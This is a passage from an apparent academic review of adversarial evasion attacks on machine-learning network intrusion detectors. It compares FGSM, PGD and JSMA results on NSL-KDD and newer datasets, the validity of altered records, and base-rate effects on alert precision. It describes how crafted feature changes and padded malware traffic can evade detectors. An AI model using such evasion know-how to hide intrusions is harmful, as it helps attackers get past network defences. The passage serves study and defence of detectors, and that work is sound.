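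How large those changes were is less clear. Debicha and colleagues repeated each attack with growing budgets and plotted the accuracy at each one. Their text does not tie the 14.13% and the 8.85% to a particular budget, and says only that the attacks succeed with sufficient distortion. Elsewhere in the paper, the budgets used to make altered training records go up to at least 0.7. Debicha's thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), contains a companion experiment on the same network design that covers budgets from 0 to 1. (The thesis also prints the FGSM formula with the sign function, so its absence from the 2021 paper was indeed a misprint.)

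A budget of 0.7 is large. On these standardised features, it lets an attacker change an error rate by as much as 0.35 and, using the standard deviation estimated in the previous section, the number of bytes sent by about 2.7 million. The experiment shows that an attacker with this budget can bring this network close to total failure, but not that a slight change is enough.

In the paper's much more modest example of a practical attack, malware on an infected computer contacts its command server over HTTP, and the attacker pads the traffic with a little crafted data until the detector classifies it as normal browsing. This padding changes byte counts and perhaps the duration. The experiment did not test how much changing only those features would lower accuracy.

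### A stricter test in 2022

Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, limited the attacker by keeping a set of features fixed, including protocol, service and connection status, and capping the perturbation at 10%. The target was a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. They chose this design after training ten networks at each of several depths and comparing the averages. Using more than three layers brought no improvement, and the number of units per layer made almost no difference.

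PGD still cut the F1 score on NSL-KDD from 83% to 38%. On CIC-IDS2017, FGSM cut it from 98% to 48%. According to the thesis, both datasets were random samples of more than 50,000 records, half of them normal and half attacks. A detector that reported every record as an attack would therefore have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, which is higher than the attacked network's F1 on either dataset.

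This result is in some ways better evidence for the fragility view than the more dramatic one from 2021, because the attacker could not turn a TCP connection into something partly TCP and partly UDP, and the attack budget had a stated limit. But these constraints were partial. The attacks still changed feature values directly rather than packets, and Debicha and colleagues acknowledge that the altered records may not resemble realistic traffic. The clean F1 of 83% also leaves less room to fall than the 99.61% accuracy of the year before, so the two losses are not comparable point for point.

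The attacker in the 2022 experiment was assumed to know the detector but not any additional defences around it. The reason given was that most detectors use well-known models and training methods, so an intruder might work out what the classifier is like. This is a fair argument for assuming the attacker knows the type of model, but the gradient calculation uses the model's exact weights, and assuming the attacker knows those is a much stronger assumption.

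### Depth, and results on newer data

Deeper networks are popular because they can represent more complicated patterns. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, a draft from October 2025, examined what the extra layers do under attack. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated enterprise traffic, not NSL-KDD. After standardising the features and removing extreme values, they trained five networks with one to five hidden layers and attacked them with FGSM at budgets of up to 0.1:

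| Hidden layers | Clean F1 | Recall at 0.06 | Recall at 0.08 | Recall at 0.1 | F1 at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 0.695 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.443 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.490 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

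The five networks score almost the same on unaltered records. At a perturbation budget of a tenth of a standard deviation, the shallowest still detects 70% of the attacks and the deepest detects none. This is perhaps the most worrying finding for anyone who deploys such a detector, because the usual tests on unaltered records would give them no reason to avoid the deepest network.

The results in the same table are somewhat reassuring at a budget of 0.04, where the networks with one to four layers still caught 99.9% of the attacks and the five-layer network caught 91.5%. For comparison, elShehaby and Matrawy ran the same experiment on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where accuracy had already fallen to about 75% at 0.04, whatever the depth. At 0.1 it was between 35% and 50%, and was highest for the networks with three or four layers. They attribute the difference to the number of inputs,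 which is 784 for an image and only 78 for a traffic record.

They attribute the effect of depth to the extra layers and parameters, which make the network more complex than its small input warrants and so more sensitive to small changes. The figures fit this explanation only roughly. The four-layer network has almost five times as many weights as the three-layer one, yet it kept more of its recall at 0.08 and 0.1. The fifth layer added only about 6% more weights, but recall fell to zero. The study trained one network of each depth, so some of the differences may be chance. It also used only FGSM, and PGD might have found weaknesses in the shallow networks that FGSM missed.

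In another 2025 test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (*Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*) attacked a neural network that sorts traffic into one benign and eleven malicious classes. Its accuracy fell from 97.54% to 1.14% under FGSM, 4.91% under DeepFool, 19.78% under JSMA and 43.47% under PGD. The FGSM result was even lower than the accuracy in the 2021 NSL-KDD experiment.

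Oddly, PGD did much less damage than FGSM. The paper lists its model settings but not its attack budgets, so PGD may have had a smaller budget, or its steps may not have used all of it. Either way, the 43.47% under PGD is little evidence of the network's strength, since the one-step FGSM attack leaves it at 1.14%.

With twelve classes, the network may have mistaken some attacks for other attacks, so the 1.14% doesn't show how many passed as benign traffic. The abstract also reports the fall as that of the complete detection system, in which the network has one-tenth of the vote and four tree-based models have the rest. But in the paper's results, the complete system stayed at 99.70% under FGSM and PGD.

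The 2026 work adds less on neural detectors. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which uses NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, reports a decay of 9.03% under FGSM for a decision tree, which is small compared with the losses of the neural networks above. Raj and colleagues test FGSM on ACI-IoT-2023 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05 of the normalised range and at a more aggressive setting. They suggest that changes of 1% may be too small to notice in the raw features. That would be far too optimistic for features with an extreme maximum, such as the byte counts in NSL-KDD, but testing several budgets does show where a detector starts to fail.

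### Two disputed inferences

Nearly all these experiments change the numbers in a record and never send a packet. elShehaby and Matrawy defend this practice by arguing that every successful change to real traffic also changes the features, so a test on the features covers attacks on the traffic. A detector that withstands every permitted change to its features is safe from any traffic that produces those changes. But a detector may also fail on a combination of features that no traffic could produce, which an intruder could not exploit. It is therefore easier to prove with feature tests that a detector is strong than that it is weak.

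Random changes to records can also evade detectors, which casts doubt on the second inference, that the gradient is responsible. In a study summarised by Alatwi and Morisset, Alhajjar and colleagues attacked eleven kinds of classifier on NSL-KDD. Their particle swarm optimisation method achieved an average evasion rate of 99.99%, while purely random changes, used as a baseline, achieved 96.19%. Either the detectors are even more fragile than the gradient attacks suggest, or the changes were so large that the records hardly resembled the originals.

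Comparing random changes with FGSM at the same budget would settle which of the two explanations is right. If a neural detector kept its accuracy under random changes of 0.1 but lost it under FGSM with that budget, the direction of the change would be responsible. Debicha and colleagues did not include this comparison in the 2021 paper, though it would have taken very little extra work.

### What an accuracy of 8.85% implies

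Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed attacks and false alarms, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden benefits only from the first. The 2021 test set contained 13,468 normal records and 11,725 attacks. Suppose the attacker had altered only the attack records and disguised every one of them. The network would have gone on classifying the normal records as before, so its accuracy would have been about

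13,468 / 25,193 = 53.5%

The network made about 98 errors on the clean test set. Even if all of them were false alarms, accuracy could not have fallen below 53.1% unless normal records were altered too. To get 8.85%, the researchers must have altered normal records and turned most of them into false alarms. The same is true of the 14.13% under FGSM and the 1.14% reported by Nguyen and colleagues, whose test set was 14% benign.

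The counts still show that the network missed most of the attacks. Under PGD it classified only about 2,230 records correctly. Even if all of those were attack records, recall was only 19% (2,230 / 11,725), so PGD hid at least 81% of the attacks. The same calculation for FGSM gives at least 70%. If the researchers had altered only the attack records, the reported accuracy would have been between 53% and 62%, but just as many attacks would have escaped detection.

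The F1 scores from 2022 allow a similar estimate. When half the records are attacks, with r for recall and f for the share of normal records that the detector flags,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

An F1 of 0.38 corresponds to a recall of 23% if there were no false alarms and 47% if every normal record caused one. Under PGD, the detector therefore missed between 53% and 77% of the attacks on NSL-KDD, assuming that the F1 is for the attack class and that the test set had the same balance of attack and normal records as the whole sample. The paper does not report recall, which would give the exact share.

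### Accuracy, F1 and the intruder

Accuracy can also make an attack look less serious than it is. Take the 2021 test set again and imagine an attack that alters only malicious records and brings recall down to 20%, while the detector raises 50 false alarms on normal traffic:

| | Detector reports attack | Detector reports normal |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attack | 2,345 | 9,380 |
| Actually normal | 50 | 13,418 |

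The accuracy is (2,345 + 13,418) / 25,193, or about 63%. Precision is 2,345 / 2,395, or 98%, and F1 for the attack class is about 33%. The detector misses four attacks out of five, and F1 reflects this failure better than accuracy does, provided the paper calculates F1 for the attack class. For the normal class, F1 would be 74%, and the plain average of the two would be 54%.

Because precision stays high, nearly every alert is still correct, and an operator reviewing the alerts would find nothing wrong with them. There are fewer alerts than there should be, but on a real network without labels, the operator could not easily tell this from a quiet day.

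The five-layer network of elShehaby and Matrawy is a real example of the same effect. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, its recall and F1 were zero, but its accuracy was still 80% because about 80% of the test records were normal and it classified all of them correctly.

False alarms and missed attacks need not rise together. Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune, a neural detector for connected household and industrial devices, using traffic from the Mirai botnet. Alatwi and Morisset report that FGSM disguised malicious traffic as normal in 100% of cases but made normal traffic look malicious in only 4%. A single accuracy figure covering both results would depend mostly on how many malicious and normal records the test contained.

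For someone hiding an attack, the figure that matters is recall on the altered attack records, or equivalently the share of them that the detector passes as normal. Recall should also be specific to the kind of attack. Of the 11,725 attack records in the 2021 test set, 9,185 were denial of service, 199 were remote-to-local and 10 were user-to-root. If the detector missed all 209 records of the last two kinds, overall recall would drop by less than two percentage points.

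Per-record figures are also most informative for these rarer attacks. An intruder who guesses a password or exploits a flaw may need only one connection, and if the detector passes it, there is no alert. A flood consists of many connections. The neptune record in the first section had 144 to the same host within two seconds, and at 20% recall the detector would be expected to flag about 29 of them. Because flood records resemble one another, it might instead miss them all. Per-record recall can't distinguish between these two outcomes, so a test of whether a flood goes undetected would have to count whole attacks.

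## The view that the measured losses are inflated

Critics accept the measured losses but doubt that they matter, because many of the altered records describe connections that cannot exist. The strongest form of this objection applies to nearly every plain FGSM or PGD result on NSL-KDD, because both attacks change every feature with a nonzero gradient, and about two-thirds of the features are valid only at 0 or 1.

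### How a record becomes impossible

An attack can break the logic of an NSL-KDD record in several ways, and some are much easier to repair than others:

| Violation | Example in NSL-KDD | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Value out of range | A same-service share of 1.1, or −0.1 for the yes/no feature "logged in" | Clip to the permitted range |
| Fractional value in a yes/no or one-hot column | 0.1 in the column for the service telnet | Round to 0 or 1 |
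| Two categories at once | A record that is partly IRC and partly telnet, or partly tcp and partly udp | Keep the largest value |
| Service or status that contradicts the protocol | A web request over ICMP, or the TCP status S0 on a UDP record | Look up the permitted combinations |
| Rate that disagrees with the counts | A same-service share of 0.20 with counts of 15 and 144 | Recompute the rate |
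| Feature outside the attacker's control | Fewer bytes in the server's reply | None, except to leave the feature alone |

The disagreement between rates and counts is easy to miss because each value looks reasonable by itself. In the neptune record from the first section, a budget of 0.1 lets FGSM raise the same-service share from 0.10 to 0.20, which would require about 29 of the 144 connections to use the same service instead of 15. FGSM also changes the two counts, but it moves each one in the direction set by that count's own gradient, without matching it to the new share.

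A record may be consistent and still describe traffic that the intruder can't produce, because the intruder doesn't control every feature. The server decides how many bytes it sends back, and the traffic features count other people's connections as well as the intruder's. An intruder can raise the number of connections to a host by opening more, but can't lower it by removing connections that other users have opened.

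The altered record also has to remain an attack. If an intruder cuts neptune's connections from 144 to 14, the record looks less suspicious, but the server stays up. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022) therefore define a successful example as one that keeps its attack behaviour, so a denial-of-service attack must still deny service. They add that this is hard to verify for NSL-KDD because today's hardware and software would respond differently from the original network.

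### Inspecting the altered records

Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, were among the first to examine the records that the attacks produce. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 256 units on NSL-KDD, scaled the features to between 0 and 1, and attacked only the malicious records of the test set. FGSM had a budget of 0.1. BIM took 100 steps of 0.001. For each attack they counted the altered records that broke three of the rules above:

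| Attack | Detection rate | Fractional yes/no or one-hot values | Several categories at once | Values out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.11% | – | – | – |
| FGSM | 24.88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 24.88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | about 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | 24.88% | 67.29% | 67.27% | 0.01% |

No FGSM or BIM records passed. More JSMA records passed because JSMA changed only about two features per record, often byte counts, which have plenty of room to increase. The Carlini and Wagner attacks almost never activated two categories at once, but they pushed values far out of range, giving one altered record a same-service share of 2.31.

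The detection rates before and after FGSM add up to 99.99%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This would happen if the attack flipped every output, including those that were already wrong, as an attack does when it pushes records away from the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. FGSM would then have hidden every malicious record the detector had caught, and the remaining 24.88% would be records the detector had missed and now flagged by accident.

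The 100% figure for out-of-range values is partly an artefact of Merzouk and colleagues running the attacks without clipping. A feature already at 0 or 1 left its range whenever the gradient pointed outwards. Clipping would have removed this violation, but the records would still have been invalid because FGSM would have put fractions into the one-hot columns. A clipped record stays intact only if the attack pushes each of its more than 80 one-hot columns outwards or leaves it unchanged.

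Rounding the categorical columns would have restored all the original categories. With a budget of 0.1, an inactive column can rise no higher than 0.1 and an active one can fall no lower than 0.9, so rounding returns both to their original values. The attack would then affect only the numerical columns. Merzouk and colleagues did not measure how many records would still have evaded the detector after rounding.

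Their fourth criterion was the semantic links between features, such as between rates and counts. They could not give a percentage for these because nobody has written the links down as explicit rules. Instead, they computed the correlations between the numerical features and found, for example, that the share of rejected connections to a host closely follows the same share for one service. An altered record that departs from a strong correlation is unusual but not necessarily impossible.

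A 2022 follow-up, also a chapter of Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), extended the analysis to three datasets and kept the same four criteria: value ranges, binary values, category membership and semantic relations. These criteria can rule records out, but a record that satisfies all four may still be one that no traffic produces.

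### Up to 80.3% invalid

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, report that up to 80.3% of the adversarial records were invalid. They present the work as a study of the Internet of Things (networks of household and industrial devices), but their experiments use NSL-KDD. They trained a perceptron with three hidden layers, ran seven attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, on the dataset's malicious records, and passed the results through a filter. The filter converts yes/no columns and protocol columns to whole numbers. It then keeps a record only if it has exactly one protocol, and a service and connection status that belong to that protocol.

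The 80.3% is the highest value for any attack, not an average. It is lower than the 100% that Merzouk and colleagues found for FGSM, probably because the filter repairs some values before it checks the record.

Grini and colleagues write that they round binary features to the nearest whole number, but their algorithm casts them to integers, which in most programming languages drops everything after the decimal point. Casting turns 0.9 into 0 instead of 1, so a TCP record whose protocol column has fallen to 0.9 ends up with no protocol and fails the test. A record passes only if the attack has not lowered any of its three active columns (protocol, service and status). If the attack were equally likely to raise or lower each column, independently of the others, 87.5% of records would fail. That is close enough to 80.3% to suggest that the result may depend heavily on the use of casting instead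 of rounding.

The filter also does not test most numerical dependencies, despite its description. It never compares a rate with the counts used to calculate it, so some of the records it classes as valid are probably invalid. The true share of invalid records could be higher or lower than the reported share.

Grini and colleagues then tried the altered records on other models, before and after filtering. They report a "severity", apparently the percentage of altered records that evade the target:

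| Target model | FGSM, before → after | PGD, before → after | C&W, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.09 → 1.61 | 53.80 → 1.70 | 35.84 → 25.55 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 35.77 → 0.76 | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.29 → 25.75 |
| Random forest | 42.11 → 4.18 | 48.03 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 |
| Convolutional network | 23.19 → 0.07 | 54.38 → 0.16 | 8.53 → 1.92 |

A k-nearest-neighbours model gives a record the most common label among the training records most similar to it. Once the invalid records are removed, FGSM and PGD have almost no effect, while C&W stays effective against every model except the convolutional network. These figures are the best quantitative support for the view that the losses are inflated.

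Two results make the collapse harder to interpret. For the support vector machine, the filtered severity is 1.70 under PGD, BIM and DeepFool, and the other traditional models show the same pattern at other values. Three different attacks should not agree to two decimals. Perhaps the conversion to whole numbers undid most of the attacks' changes, and the remaining errors are records that the model would have missed anyway. The severity of JSMA against k-nearest neighbours rises after filtering, from 35.39 to 44.13. This can happen if the percentage refers only to the records that survive the filter, in which case it doesn't show how many successful evasions remain in total.

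### From "invalid" to "safe"

The studies by Merzouk and Grini examine the output of attacks that were not constrained to produce valid records. If every record from an FGSM run is invalid, that run is no threat, but the detector may still be vulnerable to valid records within the same budget that FGSM was not designed to find.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) makes the logic precise for tools that explain a detector's output by feeding it modified records. The paper proves that a tool that uses only rule-valid records gives the same explanation for any two detectors that respond identically to those records. A tool that also uses invalid records may explain the two detectors differently, even though they respond identically to every valid record.

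The same reasoning applies to accuracy under attack. Adding a line of code that raises an alert whenever a one-hot column contains a fraction would bring the detection rate under FGSM to 100% in the 2020 experiment, which altered only malicious records. The detector would still handle all real traffic exactly as before. Results on invalid records are therefore weak evidence of whether a detector is vulnerable or robust. Testing how it behaves on traffic that could occur requires an attack that is restricted to valid records from the start.

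### Attacks that follow the protocol

Sheatsley and colleagues built such an attack, expecting the constraints of network traffic to protect detectors. They extracted these constraints from the training data, treating the protocol as the primary feature, whose value limits the values of the other features. A column is compatible with a protocol if at least one training record contains both. TCP was compatible with 112 columns, UDP with 27 and ICMP with 29.

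They then rewrote JSMA to respect these rules. Their Adaptive JSMA picks the feature that most helps to move the record towards "normal", raises or lowers it as needed, and checks whether the change fits the protocol. Suppose a UDP record uses the file-transfer service tftp_u and the attack wants to change this to ftp, which exists only over TCP:

1. The attack sets the service to ftp.
2. It finds that ftp is compatible only with TCP, and switches the protocol to TCP.
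3. It sets every feature that TCP does not allow to zero.
4. It limits all later changes to features that TCP allows.
5. It continues until the detector outputs "normal" or it has changed the permitted number of features.

The targets were five perceptrons, each trained on a fifth of KDDTrain+. Sheatsley and colleagues give detailed results for one of them, which had flagged 3,884 of the malicious test records. The attack made it classify 100% of the denial-of-service and R2L records and 99% of the probes as "normal", changing about four columns per record on average. The attack succeeded on only 3.99% of the U2R records, but there are so few of them that this hardly affects the overall success rate, which was 99% or 100% on all five networks. On UNSW-NB15, a newer dataset, the rate was 100% throughout.

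The same attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on handwritten digits and traffic signs, where no such rules apply. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that network constraints do not appear to add robustness.

They also tested attacks that could change only a randomly chosen subset of the 41 features. For each attack class, they used the 100 records that the network classified most confidently (only 17 were available for R2L). The success rate began to fall noticeably at around 12 controllable features, but was still just under 50% with five. These records were probably harder to disguise than typical ones because the network was most confident about them.

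This is strong evidence against inferring safety from constraints, but the constraints were loose. Two of the most frequent changes set the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raised the number of operations on access-control files, because both are much more common in normal traffic. Neither change makes sense for a neptune record, since an intruder cannot flood a web server by connecting to a chat service, and a connection that never opened cannot have touched any files. The extracted rules allow both changes because the record uses TCP.

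The rules also err in the other direction. The published list for UDP includes no byte counts, although UDP packets carry data, and it omits web traffic over UDP, which is common today but was unknown in 1998. Grini and colleagues object that Sheatsley's method does too little to account for numerical dependencies, such as those between duration, packet sizes and byte counts. That objection is fair, though their own filter does not check these dependencies either.

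The success rates also do not carry over to FGSM and PGD. Adaptive JSMA limits how many features change but lets each one change a lot, whereas FGSM and PGD change all of them by a limited amount. For example, Adaptive JSMA may swap one service for another, which an FGSM budget of 0.1 rules out. The near-100% success rates show that these networks have serious weaknesses among records that obey the protocol, but they are weak evidence of how much of a given FGSM loss would remain if the same rules applied.

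### Repairing records after the attack

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured this more directly. As part of their audit of explanation methods, they attacked a neural network with FGSM and PGD, repaired the altered records according to a set of rules, and tested them again. They had full access to the network and scaled the features with min-max scaling. The repair routine restores permitted categories, puts ordered statistics back in order (the longest packet can't be shorter than the average one), sets TCP-only fields to zero in other protocols, and recomputes derived values. At a budget of 0.1, the attack success rates were:

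| Attack | Without repair | After repair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 51.5% | 12.2 points |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% | 15.8 points |

These are averages over NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with no separate figure for NSL-KDD. Several of the example rules that El-Mahmoud and colleagues give concern packet lengths, which NSL-KDD does not record, so the repair may have changed less there than on the other datasets. It may instead have changed more if most of its effect comes from the categories.

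The attacks keep roughly four-fifths of their success after the repair, whereas Grini and colleagues report a near-total collapse for the same two attacks. The models and datasets differ, but so does the treatment of records that break a rule. Grini's filter discards a record that still breaks a rule after the conversion to whole numbers, while the audit fixes the violation and checks whether the record still evades the detector. A record with 0.9 in its TCP column and a disguised byte count may therefore count as a failure under the filter and as a success after repair. Repair is closer to what an intruder would do, since someone who learned from FGSM that a different byte count helps would change the byte count and leave the protocol as TCP.

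El-Mahmoud and colleagues also average the success rate over all the budgets they tested, and here PGD appears weaker than FGSM, with 52.86% against 64.09% before repair. The reason is that the two averages cover different budgets. FGSM ran at budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, PGD only from 0.01 to 0.1, so PGD's average leaves out the large budgets at which attacks succeed most. PGD succeeded on 21.1% of records at 0.01, 54.9% at 0.05 and 74.6% at 0.1. Joining these points with straight lines and dividing the area below them by the width of the range gives the published average:

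[0.04 × (21.1 + 54.9) / 2 + 0.05 × (54.9 + 74.6) / 2] / 0.09 ≈ 52.86

A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so a properly run PGD attack should not become less successful as the budget grows. If PGD's success rate had stayed at 74.6% up to a budget of 0.3, its average over the full range would have been about 67.9%, higher than FGSM's.

### Why repair understates the threat

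A repaired record is one valid record that the attacker happened to reach. An attacker who knows the rules would look for the best one. If the repaired record lies within the budget, then

loss at the repaired record ≤ highest loss over all valid records within the budget ≤ highest loss over all records within the budget

The size of the gap depends on how the rules link features. If the rules only forbid changes to some features, there is no gap on a linear detector, because FGSM treats each feature separately and restoring the forbidden ones leaves the others exactly where the best valid attack would have put them. This argument does not apply when the rules link features to one another.

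Take a detector that uses the length of the longest packet in a flow, M, and the range of packet lengths, R, which is the longest minus the shortest. All lengths are on the same scale, and the shortest packet stays at 0.1. The detector computes

z = M − 4R + 1.3

and reports an attack when z is above zero. A malicious flow has M = 0.5 and therefore R = 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, three procedures give these results:

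| Procedure | M | R | z | Detector's output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | attack | yes |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | normal | no |
| FGSM, then repair | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | attack | yes |
| Best valid change | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | normal | yes |

FGSM lowers the longest packet length, M, and raises the range, R, because each change reduces z when the other feature stays fixed. The two changes cannot occur together, since the range cannot grow while the longest packet shrinks. The repair recomputes R from the new M, which makes the record look more suspicious than the original. Yet the intruder can evade the detector just by making the longest packet longer, because this also raises R, which has four times the weight of M. A researcher who relied on attack and repair would therefore wrongly call the detector safe on this record.

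Nonlinear networks add a further problem: if PGD's earlier steps produce an impossible record, its next steps follow gradients that may be unrelated to those at nearby valid records. An attack avoids this if it applies the rules after each step or searches only among valid combinations, as Adaptive JSMA does for protocols. El-Mahmoud and colleagues formulate the corresponding optimisation problem but leave the test for future work.

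Their 58.8% for PGD would therefore be a minimum if the repair had been perfect, but it was not. They did not check whether repaired records stayed within the budget, and changing a field from 1 to 0 is ten times the change that a budget of 0.1 allows. Their rules also cover only the relations they declared, so a repaired record may satisfy all of them and still contain values that no sequence of packets would produce. The audit did not try to rebuild any traffic. These gaps bias the repaired success rate upward, although the lack of a search within the rules biases it downward.

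The 2022 experiment by Debicha and colleagues comes closest to a constrained PGD attack on NSL-KDD. It kept protocol, service and connection status fixed, but the attack could still make a record's rates inconsistent with its counts. No one has measured how much of the resulting fall in F1 came from these inconsistent records.

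## The view that clean benchmark scores mislead

The fragility and inflation views differ on the loss, but both take the clean score as given. The third view is that the clean score itself is misleading. If a detector that scores 99% on NSL-KDD would miss a third of the attacks on another network even without evasion, measuring the loss from 99% overstates how much protection the evasion attack removed.

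### The same models on two test sets

Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, tested six common models on NSL-KDD in two ways. Their interest was cryptojacking, the covert use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and they used NSL-KDD as a stand-in because they knew of no public dataset of cryptojacking in the cloud. When they split KDDTrain+ at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, accuracy was above 99.5%. When they trained on KDDTrain+ and tested on KDDTest+, they got these results:

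| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 80.47% | 67.9% | 96.9% | 2.9% |
| LightGBM | 80.35% | 67.7% | 96.8% | 2.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 78.25% | 64.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Decision tree | 77.66% | 63.1% | 96.4% | 3.1% |
| Random forest | 77.17% | 62.0% | 96.7% | 2.8% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.76% | 61.0% | 97.1% | 2.4% |

Nearly all the new errors are missed attacks. XGBoost's scores imply that about 57% of KDDTest+ consists of attacks, or roughly 12,800 records. XGBoost missed about 4,100 of them and raised about 280 false alarms. On the random split, accuracy above 99.5% means recall was at least 98.9%, so every model lost more than 30 points of recall when the test file changed, even though no attacker had altered a record.

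Neural networks show a similar difference. Debicha and colleagues measured their 99.61% on a held-out part of KDDTrain+. The perceptron that Merzouk and colleagues attacked detected only 75.11% of the malicious records in its test set before the attack.

The problem predates NSL-KDD. Tavallaee and colleagues found that all 21 of their models correctly labelled the same 97.97% of records in the KDD Cup 99 training file, counting duplicates, and the same 86.64% in the test file. Each model had trained on only 50,000 records with the software's default settings. Many papers had taken both training and test records from the training file, and a simple standard method could score about 98% on such a test.

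KDDTest+ is not a neutral estimate of performance on a real network either, because Tavallaee and colleagues thinned out the easy records to spread the models' scores apart. Their counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. XGBoost made about 4,400 errors on KDDTest+. If all of them were on records that at least one of the 21 models had also got wrong, its accuracy on other selections from the same test data would be as follows:

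| Test records | Number | Labelled correctly by all 21 models | XGBoost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDDTest+ | 22,544 | 47% | 80.5% (measured) |
| KDDTest−21, which leaves out the easiest records | 11,850 | 0% | about 63% |
| All distinct records before thinning | 77,289 | 83% | about 94% |

Duplicate records can change a score just as much. A support vector machine scored only 65.01% on the original test file because it mislabelled one record that appears there many times. That record appears only once in KDDTest+, where the model's score rose while the other six methods' scores fell.

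### How much the new attack types explain

The usual explanation for the gap is that KDDTest+ contains attack types absent from KDDTrain+, such as the scanning tools mscan and saint and the denial-of-service attacks apache2 and processtable. These account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. *Jev-IDS* (2026) uses 2,000 records sampled from KDDTest+ for its evaluation. Of the 1,126 attacks in that sample, 300 (27%) are of a type that never occurs in KDDTrain+.

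A detector that caught every attack of a familiar type and missed every attack of a new type would therefore have a recall of about 73%, and all six models did worse. New types would have to make up 32% of the attacks to explain XGBoost's recall on their own, and 39% to explain that of k-nearest neighbours. If the sample is representative, the models also missed at least 7% to 17% of the attacks whose types they had trained on, depending on the model, compared with at most about 1% on the random split.

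A likely reason, which Tavallaee and colleagues mention, is that the test data follow a different probability distribution from the training data. An attack with the same name in both files can produce different connections, for example because it targets another service or runs longer.

Normal traffic also differs between the two files. The models could have flagged at most 0.9% of normal records on the random split, compared with 2.4% to 3.1% on KDDTest+. This increase matters more on a network where attacks are rare, even though it looks small next to the fall in recall.

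### One million flows and a hundred attacks

Suppose a network carries one million flows, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- It catches 99 of the 100 attacks.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 normal flows, which is 9,999 false alarms.
- Precision is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

The detector's accuracy is 99%, but about 99 of every 100 alerts are false. Attacks make up only 0.01% of the traffic, so a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. On KDDTrain+, where 46.5% of the records are attacks, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 98.9%.

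*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces this problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to judge the test by its accuracy and forget how rare the disease is. Axelsson then considers a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector flags all 20 of these records, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. If the rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alerts are genuine.

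Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. In the example with a million flows, keeping false alarms to even half of all alarms would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000.

NSL-KDD is too small to show that a detector meets such a requirement. If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal records, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. KDDTest+ has about 9,700 normal records, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of 0.03%. On a million flows, that rate would produce about 309 false alarms, and only 24% of the alerts would be genuine. The six models of Chakravorty and Elsayed perform far worse than this. At XGBoost's measured rates, there would be 68 genuine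 alerts and about 29,000 false ones.

High overall scores can hide poor performance on attacks when attacks are rare in the test data. Chakravorty and Elsayed ran the same six models on DS2OS, an Internet of Things dataset in which attacks made up 2.8% of the test records. The five tree-based models had an accuracy of about 96% and an F1 of 0.97, weighted by class size. For the attack class alone, their precision was only 0.43 and their F1 was 0.59. Labelling every record as normal would have given a higher accuracy, 97.2%.

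The AUC, which Wang used to measure the damage from FGSM, is also misleading because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with artificial data in which one class is 100 times larger than the other. The ROC curve looks excellent, but precision is too low for many security uses.

The 1% precision figure rests on an assumption about how rare attacks are, and Axelsson acknowledged that his own probabilities were subjective. The share of malicious flows depends heavily on the kind of attack, since a single flood such as neptune can produce more of them than the 100 in the example. An operator can also combine related alerts, or raise the alert threshold and accept lower recall. The base-rate problem is therefore most serious for intrusions that take a single connection, such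 as many R2L and U2R attacks.

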